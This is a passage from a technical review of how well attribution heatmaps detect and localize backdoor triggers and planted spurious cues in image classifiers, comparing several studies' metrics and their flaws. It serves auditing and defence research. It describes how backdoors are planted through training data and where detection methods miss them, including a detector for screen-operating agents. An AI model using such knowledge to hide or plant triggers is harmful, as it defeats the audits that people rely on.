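A network can look normal on 50 ordinary photographs and still misbehave on particular inputs. Researchers use the word "localization" both for finding the images on which a network behaves abnormally (image-level) and for finding the responsible part of a single image, such as the patch that sets off a backdoor (pixel-level). Heatmaps of backdoored networks do very well on one test of image-level localization but poorly on most tests of pixel-level localization.

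### Ranking abnormal images above normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt tested image-level localization on their 14 networks with subtle anomalies, because each of these behaves abnormally on a known kind of input. For each network, they collected 40 random ImageNet photographs as normal images and 40 abnormal images. For a backdoored network, the abnormal images were photographs with the trigger added, and for a network trained on printed class numbers, they were photographs with the number added. For a network with a missing class, they were photographs from that class. For the blurred-face network, they were harmonica photographs with a face in them, because accuracy fell most on the harmonica class.

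They then calculated the network's anomaly score for each of the 80 images. If a method localizes well, the abnormal images should score higher. Pairing each of the 40 abnormal images with each of the 40 normal ones gives 1,600 pairs, and the AUROC is the percentage in which the abnormal image scores higher. Perfect separation gives 100%, and guessing gives about 50%.

| Method | Backdoor (6 networks) | Missing class (3) | Printed class number (4) | Blurred faces (1) |
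|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 100% | 43–69% | 69–80% | 87% |
| Integrated gradients | 94–99% | 46–61% | 42–85% | 85% |
| Grad-CAM | 95–99% | 58–81% | 53–55% | 76% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 96–100% | 40–74% | 51–70% | 79% |
| Caricatures (7 layers, scored separately) | 37–93% | 32–67% | 39–77% | 28–82% |

Denain and Steinhardt treat anything between 40% and 60% as indistinguishable from chance, and describe this as a 95% interval. It seems slightly too narrow. With *n* normal and *m* abnormal images, the standard deviation of the AUROC under pure guessing is

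√( (n + m + 1) / (12nm) )

which is 6.5 percentage points for 40 and 40. The 95% interval is then about 37% to 63%, so the 61% that integrated gradients reached on one of the missing classes is still compatible with guessing.

In the experiment, 54% of the values fall between 40% and 60%, which is near chance, and only 31% exceed 70%, the team's threshold for acceptable performance. These totals make heatmaps look worse than they are, because caricatures contribute seven values per network and each attribution method contributes only one. About two thirds of the caricature values fall between 40% and 60%, compared with about a quarter of the values for attribution maps.

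### What the heatmaps add to the labels

The results on backdoors are near-perfect because Denain and Steinhardt made each network's attribution map for the class that network ranked highest. When a photograph of a harvester contains the trigger, the reference networks' maps are for "harvester", while the backdoored network's map is for the attacker's chosen class. Maps for different classes are likely to differ. The heatmaps add little here, because the wrong label already reveals the triggered image.

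The missing-class results show that a changed label isn't enough to change the heatmap. A network trained without backpacks also labels them differently from the reference networks, but only 2 of the 33 missing-class values exceed 70%. This is probably because the network still responds to the backpack but labels it as something similar, such as a purse, so the heatmap highlights the same object. Both values above 70%, 81% for Grad-CAM and 74% for guided Grad-CAM, come from the network trained without Welsh springer spaniels. The team included a dog breed because they expected its absence to be harder to detect among ImageNet's many dogs.

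Printed class numbers are a better test of what heatmaps can add. The number indicates the correct class, so the suspect network and the reference networks will usually agree on the label even if only the suspect uses the number. Grad-CAM scored about chance on this test, at 53% to 55%. Its coarse grid may be the reason, although Grad-CAM did well on backdoors, where the label changes. Integrated gradients scored 82%, 77% and 85% on networks trained with the number on 10%, 30% and 50% of their images. This is useful, but a score of 80% still means that one pair in five is ranked wrongly.

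On the network that had seen a number on every training image, the AUROC for integrated gradients fell to 42%. Denain and Steinhardt found it surprising that the strongest cue was harder to localize. One explanation is that the test's labels are reversed for this network. It had never seen a photograph without a number, so the 40 "normal" photographs are the unfamiliar ones, and their heatmaps may be at least as strange as those for the numbered photographs. If so, the AUROC should fall below 50%. It falls further, into the thirties, with the other two distance networks that Denain and Steinhardt tried.

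Detection of the blurred-face network depended heavily on the choice of images. No method detected it from random photographs in the main experiment, but all four attribution methods separated the harmonica photographs from ordinary ones, with AUROCs of 76% to 87%. Part of this separation might arise because the harmonica photographs are all of one kind, while the ordinary ones are mixed. Dividing by the reference networks' disagreement on each image should remove much of that effect. Scoring a thirteenth normal network on the same 80 images would show whether any of it remains.

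### Methods that detect a backdoor but don't find its trigger images

Caricatures detected all six backdoored networks from ordinary photographs, but most of them failed to separate triggered photographs from clean ones. Integrated gradients detected only one of the six networks, but separated triggered photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 94%.

The results for individual caricature layers show the same split. A middle layer detected five of the six backdoored networks, but its AUROCs for triggered images were between 50% and 56%. The deepest layer tested detected none of the six, but its AUROCs were 82% to 93% on five of them and 69% on the other. Caricatures can therefore localize backdoors if the inspector chooses a late layer, but a late layer is a poor choice for detection.

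Detection requires the network's heatmaps for ordinary photographs to be unusual, while image-level localization requires its heatmaps for triggered photographs to be more unusual still. If planting a backdoor changes how a middle layer responds to everything, the anomaly scores of all 80 images rise together and the ranking doesn't improve. Near the output, a backdoored network may process clean photographs almost normally, but a triggered photograph has to produce activations that lead to the attacker's class.

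Denain and Steinhardt suggest that attribution maps do better with triggers and faces because the maps highlight specific regions. They point out that this should also help with the printed numbers, but the maps do less well there. The difference in labels explains both results.

### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues tested whether heatmaps locate a backdoor's trigger at the pixel level. They used a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same planted backdoors, which are part of a larger benchmark, and tested only the backdoors triggered by a patch. The patches, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, measured 64 by 64 pixels and appeared at random positions in photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The team applied 16 attribution methods to 100 photographs with a patch and compared each heatmap with the patch's position.

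The true position is a mask *g* with a 1 at every pixel of the patch and a 0 everywhere else. The score for a heatmap *m* is the Pearson correlation between the two,

r = Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √( Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)² × Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)² )

where *i* runs over the pixels and m̄ and ḡ are the averages. It equals 1 if the heatmap is uniformly bright inside the patch and uniformly dark outside, and it is about 0 if the heatmap is unrelated to the patch.

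For comparison, the team also scored a simple edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes sharply and does not use the network. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat it. Five others did modestly better on average, including plain gradient maps and LIME, which hides different combinations of image regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, did not beat the edge detector on average.

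An edge detector is a demanding baseline because a pasted smiley face is visually conspicuous. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that several attribution methods beat a random baseline in object classification, but a random map is much easier to beat than an edge map. The edge detector also shows how heatmaps can mislead an inspector. If a heatmap highlights a bright sticker, the inspector may conclude that the network relies on the sticker, even if the heatmap would highlight any object with strong edges. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that this problem is general, and that these explanations depend more on a feature's prominence than on its usefulness for the task.

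However, the correlation score also favours filled regions over outlines. A heatmap that marked only the outline of the patch, three pixels wide, would show a person the trigger immediately, but its correlation with the filled square is only 0.41. A block of 96 by 96 pixels that contains the patch and has more than twice its area scores 0.63. Occlusion covers the image one block at a time and so tends to produce filled regions, which may partly explain why it won. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features.

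The sign of the attributions may matter too. The heatmaps compared with the edge detector had values from −1 to 1, and pixels that lowered the class score got negative values. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) found that gradient-based methods locate triggers better when one ignores the sign. Some of the methods that did worse than the edge detector might therefore have done better if the sign had been ignored.

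### Boxes around the trigger

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) had earlier run a similar test in *What Do You See?* on 36 backdoored VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks. Half of the networks had one trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight triggers each, which differed in texture, colour or shape and each led to a different wrong label. They tested seven attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the versions that contained a trigger and were misclassified by the network.

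They ran an edge detector over each heatmap and drew the smallest box around all the edges it found. They then measured how well this box overlapped with the true trigger box using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They also replaced everything inside the detected box with the original pixels and recorded how often the network returned to the correct label, which they call the recovering rate.

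No method was best throughout. The highest average IoU for any combination of method and network was 0.80, for guided Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 with a 40-pixel square in the corner. Most values were far lower. On the networks with a 60-pixel square at a random position, the results were:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
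| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Occlusion | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Occlusion does very badly here, although Casper and colleagues found it the most reliable method with patches of almost the same size. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to its fixed grid of positions, which may not line up with a randomly placed trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, since Casper and colleagues also placed their patches at random. The two experiments use different triggers and score heatmaps differently, and their occluding windows may also differ in size, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Occlusion's success in one benchmark isn't a good reason to rely on it alone.

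Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. LIME had the best recovering rate for 14 of the 18 networks with eight triggers, often 100%. But a box that covered the whole photograph would also restore the original image, so a high recovering rate doesn't show that the box is accurate. For triggers that differed in shape, LIME's average IoU was only 0.13 to 0.18. A box that contains the whole trigger and has an IoU of 0.17 is about six times as large as the trigger.

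The boxes can also give a good heatmap a low score. If a heatmap perfectly marks a 60-by-60-pixel trigger in one corner of a 224-by-224-pixel image but also marks a speck in the opposite corner, the box stretches across the whole image and the IoU is 0.07. A person looking at the heatmap would probably ignore the speck.

A network may also use only part of the trigger. Lin and colleagues replaced most of a trigger with the original pixels and found that the rest could still cause the wrong label. If part of a grey square is enough, a faithful heatmap might mark only that part and overlap little with the full square. Yang and colleagues similarly object that the earlier test doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in the prediction.

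### Newer tests of the same kind

Yang and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on ResNet-18 networks that had learned a semi-transparent watermark as the trigger. They measured trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that were among the highest-scoring pixels in each heatmap. Methods that score individual pixels, such as integrated gradients and guided Grad-CAM, generally did better than Grad-CAM, which is too coarse to follow a watermark's outline. This agrees with most of Lin and colleagues' results, in which guided Grad-CAM's IoU was on average 73% higher than Grad-CAM's.

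They also found that making the watermark more opaque, and so more visible, did not make it easier to locate. This is some evidence against the view that heatmaps mainly highlight whatever is conspicuous. They suggest that a clear trigger is easy to learn, so the network's weights need less adjustment to respond to it. The share of training images with the trigger also had little effect.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that as more CIFAR-10 training images carried a planted patch, more of the top 10% of highlighted pixels fell inside it. This result differs from the findings on ordinary heatmaps but doesn't contradict them, because the paper uses a new method that traces a prediction back to regions of training images.

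New methods can do much better than older ones on cues that their developers planted. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests both kinds of localization on classifiers that take an image together with text. Its method compares the attribution for each input with those for a set of reference inputs. At one threshold, it flagged every tested image with a planted cue and 73.8% of the texts with one, with no false alarms. It also located the image cues with an IoU of 0.97 on handwritten digits and 0.84 on medical images. The best competing method that scored individual inputs reached 0.56 and 0.15. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, so it would be useful to test the method on cues that someone else planted.

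### A different heatmap need not mark the trigger

Denain and Steinhardt report near-perfect localization of backdoors, while Casper and colleagues and Lin and colleagues report that most methods fail. The more important difference between the studies is how they define success, which Denain and Steinhardt mention. They also mention that Lin and colleagues considered more sophisticated attacks, but this seems unlikely to explain much, since both teams planted their backdoors through the training data.

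In an example from Lin and colleagues, a backdoored network labels any photograph with a yellow square as "tench", a kind of fish. On a clean photograph of a harvester, the heatmap highlighted the harvester. When the team added a yellow square in the corner, the heatmap highlighted some hay instead. This heatmap doesn't help locate the trigger, and its overlap with the square would be close to zero. But a normal network's heatmap would presumably still highlight the harvester, so the two heatmaps would differ greatly and the image would still receive a high anomaly score.

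A heatmap can also highlight the right pixels without helping to detect that the image is anomalous. For example, a backdoored network's heatmap can cover a yellow square trigger perfectly, but it may not look unusual if a normal network's heatmap also highlights the square because of its sharp edges.

*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) shows intermediate cases, in which triggers shift Grad-CAM maps from a clear focus on the object to a localized or scattered response around the patches. Localization can also be imprecise outside image classification. *IDEA* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for programs that operate a computer through its screen. With pop-up windows as triggers, it raised an alarm on every triggered step and on 16.5% of clean ones. The centre of the region it marked was inside the pop-up in 99.3% of correct alarms, but the IoU between the region and the pop-up never exceeded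 0.5, so the detector can show an operator where to look but can't mark the trigger precisely enough to cut it out.

### An auditor who doesn't have the trigger

All of these tests give the method an image that already contains the trigger or cue. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and consider it generous to attribution methods. Denain and Steinhardt call their localization test much easier than the real task, in which an auditor has to anticipate which inputs a network will fail on. Half of their backdoors were also unusually strong, with the trigger on 30% to 50% of the training images.

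An AUROC of 99% on backdoors doesn't help an auditor who has no triggered image to rank. The figures are more relevant to spurious cues, because an auditor who has the training data also has images with the cue, even without knowing what it is. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) takes advantage of this by dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by attribution, and comparing the rankings of three networks over a whole dataset. A number that always appears in the same corner of the images could stand out in this comparison even if it is hard to see in any single heatmap.

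Heatmaps are also more useful once a network is running and someone has a suspicious image. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes SentiNet, a defence that pastes the most highlighted region of an image onto other images. If these are misclassified too, the region probably contains a trigger. Because this tests the region's effect on the network directly, a heatmap that has merely picked out a conspicuous object won't cause a false alarm. Another defence, Februus, removes the highlighted region and fills the gap before the network classifies the image. Februus depends more on the heatmap's accuracy, since a remaining piece of the trigger may still produce the wrong label.

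## Spurious cues planted in training data, known and unknown to the inspector

A heatmap can expose a spurious cue even when the label is correct, but how much it helps depends on what the inspector already knows. An inspector who suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's tag can choose X-rays with the tag and check whether the heatmap highlights it. An inspector who doesn't suspect this may look only at X-rays without the tag, or may see the tag highlighted and not realise that this is a problem.

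### Birds against the sky and dogs in bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on a cue they had planted. They trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, using about 10,000 photographs. They then pasted every bird onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a second network of the same design on these images. To confirm that the second network had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals. It classified sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97% of the time.

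They compared heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is older than LPIPS and doesn't use a neural network. The computer slides a small window over both pictures. If *u* and *v* are the contents of the window in the two pictures, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σᵤᵥ, their similarity is

SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / ( (μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂) )

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated noise.

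If the network relies only on the background, the ideal heatmap is bright everywhere except on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against this ideal, while random noise scored almost zero. The other two methods scored 0.06 and 0.08. Both are variants of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image to remove speckle. One squares the result, and the other takes the variance instead of the average. This probably leaves most of the heatmap nearly black, so it poorly matches a uniformly bright background.

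The team also used a more lenient target, the method's own heatmap for the background alone, with the animal's place blacked out. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 on this target, and one of the two that had just failed scored highest, at 0.98. Since the target comes from the method under test, a method that always produces nearly black heatmaps will pass easily.

Neither comparison includes a network trained on the original photographs. Such a network's heatmaps might also be fairly bright in the background. The scores therefore show that the heatmaps are consistent with the cue, but not how well they distinguish the faulty network from a sound one.

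### Wrong labels, reset weights and unfamiliar inputs

Adebayo and colleagues tried the same methods on three other faults. To imitate labelling errors, they flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They then compared the heatmap for a mislabelled image with the heatmap from a network trained on the same image with the correct label. For every method, the two heatmaps had an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. A heatmap shows only where the evidence is, and a dog's outline probably matters to the output whether the network has learned to label the dog "dog" or "bird".

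One experiment simulated a software bug by resetting the layers of a VGG-16 to random values, starting from the output. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and several related methods barely changed when the upper layers were random. A similar experiment in 2018 had the same result. These methods therefore can't reveal damage to those layers, although the network's wrong labels would.

The third fault was an input from the wrong domain. The team used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and compared the heatmaps of a network trained on it with those of networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. For gradient maps, the SSIM was 0.70, 0.70 and 0.57, so the heatmaps looked fairly similar. But the rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels by importance, was within 0.003 of zero in all three cases. Visual similarity between heatmaps is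 therefore almost no evidence that the networks use the same pixels.

Part of the resemblance comes from the clothing pictures. With a black baseline, integrated gradients always leaves a black background dark, so the outline of a shirt will appear in any network's heatmap. An inspector who sees this outline may conclude that the network recognises shirts, even if it was never trained on clothing.

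### Fifty-four people as quality testers

To find out whether people could use the heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list. Most had some experience with machine learning. The researchers asked them to imagine testing products for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed the network had predicted and a heatmap. They then rated whether the network was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

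Three of the four faults (random training labels, a reset output layer, and breeds the network had never seen) led to visibly wrong predictions. Participants rejected these networks mostly because of the wrong breed names and rarely because of the heatmaps.

The fourth network had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as a canyon for beagles and a road for pugs. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so the predictions would mostly have been correct and participants had to rely on other evidence. Their mean ratings were:

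| Heatmap shown | Normal network | Network that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The results for the fourth network don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that people "rely, primarily, on model predictions". With gradient maps and SmoothGrad, ratings fell by 1.5 and 1.8 points, and most participants said that the heatmap did not highlight what they had expected. With integrated gradients, the faulty network scored slightly higher than the normal one. Whether people notice a background cue may therefore depend on the kind of heatmap they see.

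However, the study had no group that saw only photographs and predictions. A series of pugs pasted onto roads may look suspicious without any heatmap, so the photographs may have caused part of the fall in ratings. Adebayo and colleagues add that participants might rely less on predictions in a task where they can't judge the labels themselves. For example, few people can tell from an X-ray whether a classifier has graded arthritis correctly.

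### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The background cue filled most of each picture, and the participants saw it every time. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied inspectors who do not know which cue to look for. They used hand X-rays that a network sorts into five age groups, knee X-rays that it sorts into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they added a cue to the training images of one class only. The cue was a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

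They measured how strongly a network relied on a cue with a spurious score. If *j* is the class that had the cue in training, the score is

P( label of x with the cue added is j, given that the label of x without it is not j )

Suppose a hand classifier assigns 160 of 200 untagged X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", the class with the tag. If adding the tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 144 of those 160, the score is 144/160 = 0.90. The team counted a network as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. Networks in between counted as neither, so the experiment covers strong reliance on a cue but not partial reliance.

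An inspector can compute the spurious score from the network's outputs alone. If they suspect that the network relies on a tag, they can paste it onto some images and count how many predicted labels change, which is a more direct test than any heatmap. Heatmaps are more useful for a known cue that is hard to add or remove, such as the weather in a photograph.

With SSIM as the yardstick, the team calculated three main measures for gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation:

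- The known-cue measure compares the spurious network's heatmap for an image with the cue to an ideal map that marks only the cue. It should be high.
- The unknown-cue measure compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal network for an image without the cue. A high value means that an inspector who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the heatmaps of the two networks for an image with the cue. A high value means that the normal network may seem to rely on the cue as well.

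For gradient maps on tagged hand X-rays, the known-cue measure was 0.65. The team counts 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity, so the heatmaps marked the tag to some extent. The unknown-cue measure was 0.37, in the team's range for weak similarity, and the false-alarm measure was 0.51.

### A sound network can appear to rely on the tag

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's heatmap for a tagged image directly with the ideal map. Placed next to the known-cue measure, it shows whether an inspector could tell the two networks apart. In this table, "relies" stands for the network that relies on the tag:

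| Method | Hands, relies | Hands, normal | Knees, relies | Knees, normal | Dogs, relies | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The two networks' scores never differ by more than 0.21. For gradient maps of dogs, the normal network's heatmap is even closer to the ideal map than the heatmap of the network that relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues rank guided backpropagation best for known cues, and it has the highest scores for the faulty network. But it also has the highest scores for the normal network, so an inspector who sees a bright tag in one of its heatmaps learns little about which kind of network produced it.

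The tag's sharp edges may explain part of this, as they may for pasted patches. SSIM may explain another part. Where both pictures are black, the means and variances in the formula are zero, so the similarity is exactly 1. An ideal map for a small tag is almost entirely black. If the tag fills 5% of the image, a completely black heatmap would still score above 0.9, although it shows nothing. Real heatmaps aren't completely black, but the faint ones the team obtained for hand X-rays may have scored higher because of this effect.

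### The unknown-cue measure lacks a baseline

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-cue measure that heatmaps for ordinary images do not reveal a hidden cue. For the tag, the measure was between 0.32 and 0.42 for gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. On their scale, though, values below 0.4 mean weak similarity. Taken literally, most of the methods gave clearly different heatmaps for the faulty and normal networks, as an inspector would want.

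These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the heatmaps of two *normal* networks are. The paper compares its values only with random noise and pairs of unrelated natural images, both of which score below 0.005. If two normal hand classifiers with different seeds also produce gradient maps with an SSIM of 0.37, the faulty network is no more unusual than any other, and the paper's conclusion is correct. If they score 0.60 instead, their dissimilarity is 0.40 and the faulty network's is 0.63, about 1.6 times as large, which would be a strong sign of an anomaly.

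The team trained five networks of each kind with different seeds, so it could have calculated this baseline from those networks. Until someone calculates it, the unknown-cue measure is not evidence that heatmaps fail or that they succeed.

Even a large difference would show only that something is unusual about the network. An inspector would still have to work out from heatmaps of untagged X-rays that the network relies on a tag, and these heatmaps can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

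### Concepts and influential training images

The 2022 study also tested concept activation vectors. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six anatomical regions that doctors use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and the team added the spurious cues as further concepts. When they tested the tag or the stripes directly, the scores showed reliance on them in the spurious network but not in the normal one, so concept activation seems less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the two networks.

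To avoid choosing concepts by hand, an inspector could try an existing method that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. In the team's trial, this method separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of cases, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

Training-point ranking orders the training images by their estimated influence on the network's error for a given test image. If the test image has a tag and the most influential training images have tags too, the network probably relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues found that this worked for all three cues, as long as the inspector chose a test image with the cue.

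They also warn against a common quality check for such rankings, which counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. This share went up when the network relied on a cue that appeared in only one class, because all the images with the cue had the same label. The faulty network therefore scored higher on this check than the normal one.

### Two hundred people, with and without a warning

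For their second user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people with very mixed experience, from machine-learning researchers to people with no knowledge of the field. They told one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. They saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept activation scores, influential training images, or only the network's predictions. The median ratings were:

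| Shown to participants | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had been warned and saw concept activation scores rejected the spurious network, with a median of 2. The paper therefore concludes that none of the methods works for an unknown cue. The table supports this if the standard is outright rejection. A developer who relied on people in the unwarned group would probably have released the network or asked for more tests.

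But the table contains weak evidence that some methods help. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave both networks a 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad or concept activation rated the spurious network one point below the normal one. The warning did not increase this difference, though it lowered both ratings for concept activation by a point, moving the spurious network from "unsure" to "no". The warning may therefore have made people generally more cautious without making them better at telling the networks apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but comparing each person's ratings of the two networks might settle it.

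### A trained classifier in the inspector's place

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to the claim that explanations fail for unknown cues. They first tested the unknown-cue measure on artificial heatmaps, which they drew by hand-written rules for a toy task with hearts and ovals. The "ideal" heatmaps marked a striped cue, or the place where it would have been, whenever the imaginary network relied on it. Others were pure noise. The measure was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, so it could hardly distinguish a perfect method from a useless one.

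Noise scores 0.996 here, while Adebayo and colleagues report nearly zero for random images. The constants in the SSIM formula are one possible reason for the difference. If the pixel values are small compared with c₁ and c₂, the constants dominate and any two pictures score close to 1. SSIM values from studies that scale their heatmaps differently are therefore not comparable.

Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell whether a heatmap came from a network trained on data with a spurious cue or from a normal network. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 networks of each kind on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the second classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30. Its test accuracy is the divergence score, with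 50% as chance.

For integrated gradients, the accuracy on images *without* the cue was as follows. The team used two collections of shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the "cue class" is the class that had the cue in training:

| Cue | dSprites, cue class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, cue class | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 90% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
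| Noise | 86% | 61% | 100% | 98% |

Heatmaps for ordinary images therefore contain information about a cue they can't show directly. On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a spurious network almost without error from a heatmap of a shape that never had the cue in training. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use. They suggest that learning a cue for one class changes how the network processes other classes.

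Influential training images and concept-based explanations also beat chance, but less consistently. On dSprites images with and without the cue, influential training images outperformed heatmaps, with overall accuracies of 80% to 89%. On 3dshapes, their accuracy was only 68% to 87%, while that of heatmaps was close to 100%.

This reply weakens the claim that the heatmaps contain no trace of an unknown cue, but it doesn't help an inspector much. The second classifier learned from networks with the same cue it later had to detect. Someone who can train 70 networks with the right cue already knows what to look for and could measure the spurious score. A useful test would train the second classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, for example, and then check whether it recognises networks that rely on noise.

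The results on simple shapes may also overstate how visible a cue is in practice. Any systematic difference between the two groups' training other than the cue could help the second classifier, and photographs vary much more than computer-generated shapes.

### Why networks trained on printed numbers stood out

Denain and Steinhardt found that integrated gradients, applied to ordinary photographs without printed class numbers, detected all four of their networks that had been trained with the numbers. This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who reported that the same method failed on images without the spurious cue. Several differences between the experiments can explain the conflicting results.

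The most important difference is that the anomaly score includes a baseline, which the unknown-cue measure lacks. For integrated gradients and the tag, the unknown-cue measure was between 0.35 and 0.39. This might well have counted as a detection if the heatmaps of normal networks are more similar to one another than that. The two sets of measurements may therefore not conflict.

Denain and Steinhardt also gain sensitivity by averaging over 50 photographs. Suppose that normal networks' scores for a single photograph scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that a faulty network scores 1.05 on average. A single heatmap would not reveal the fault. But if the scatter is independent between photographs, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.10/√50 ≈ 0.014, so the faulty network's mean score is about three and a half standard deviations above normal. A person who looks at heatmaps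 one at a time can't do this averaging.

The cues also differ in how many classes they identify. The printed numbers identify all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so learning to use them can affect how the network handles any photograph. The hospital tag identifies only one of five classes, so an inspector would expect weaker side effects on the other four. The lower accuracies that Cardozo and colleagues found for other classes on dSprites fit this expectation.

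Finally, the two teams set the inspector different tasks. An inspector can learn from a high anomaly score that a network is unusual, but not that it relies on a number in the corner. Adebayo and colleagues want the inspector to recognise that the network relies on a cue, which is harder. An inspector can therefore detect an unusual network from ordinary images and still fail to identify the cue.

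### Cues without a location

A heatmap shows only where the important pixels are, which works well for a tag but not for a property such as blur. If a network recognises pre-puberty hands by the blurred background, a faithful heatmap would highlight the background, but the inspector might consider objects, lighting or the shape of the frame before blur.

In the 2022 study, even the known-cue measure was only 0.13 to 0.35 for blur, so the heatmaps did not match the expected region well. Concept activation also missed the blur when the team tested for it directly. Adebayo and colleagues note a similar 2021 result from Zhou and colleagues, who found attribution methods ineffective for cues that people can't easily see.

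However, the figures for blur are not entirely consistent. A separate table in the 2022 paper lists values of 0.49 to 0.92, under an unexplained abbreviation, for the hand classifier that relied on blur. Its values for the tag are close to the known-cue measure. If the table reports that measure, the heatmaps marked the blurred region much better than the main result suggests.

Random noise over the whole image has no location. Cardozo and colleagues found that it was harder to detect on dSprites than a square or stripe, with an overall accuracy of 72% compared with 80% and 83%. On 3dshapes, the accuracy for noise was still 99%. A cue without a location can therefore leave a statistical trace in heatmaps, but this trace doesn't tell a person what the cue is.

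### Tracing an error back to the training images

A spurious cue can also cause errors when it is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a network trained to distinguish sheep from cows. Every training image of a sheep had a red square in the bottom right corner, but the test images had none, and the network often labelled sheep as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The heatmap can't reveal the cause, because it can't show a square that isn't in the image.

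The paper's own method produces a heatmap of a training image instead. For the test image and a training image, the computer calculates the gradient of the error with respect to the network's weights, which gives two long lists of numbers, g_test and g_train. Their cosine similarity is

s = (g_test · g_train) / ( ‖g_test‖ ‖g_train‖ )

If *s* is high, a training step that reduces the error on the training image would also reduce it on the test image. If *s* is strongly negative, it would make the test error worse. After finding influential training images in this way, the computer calculates how *s* changes with each of their pixels:

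M(i) = ∂s / ∂x_train(i)

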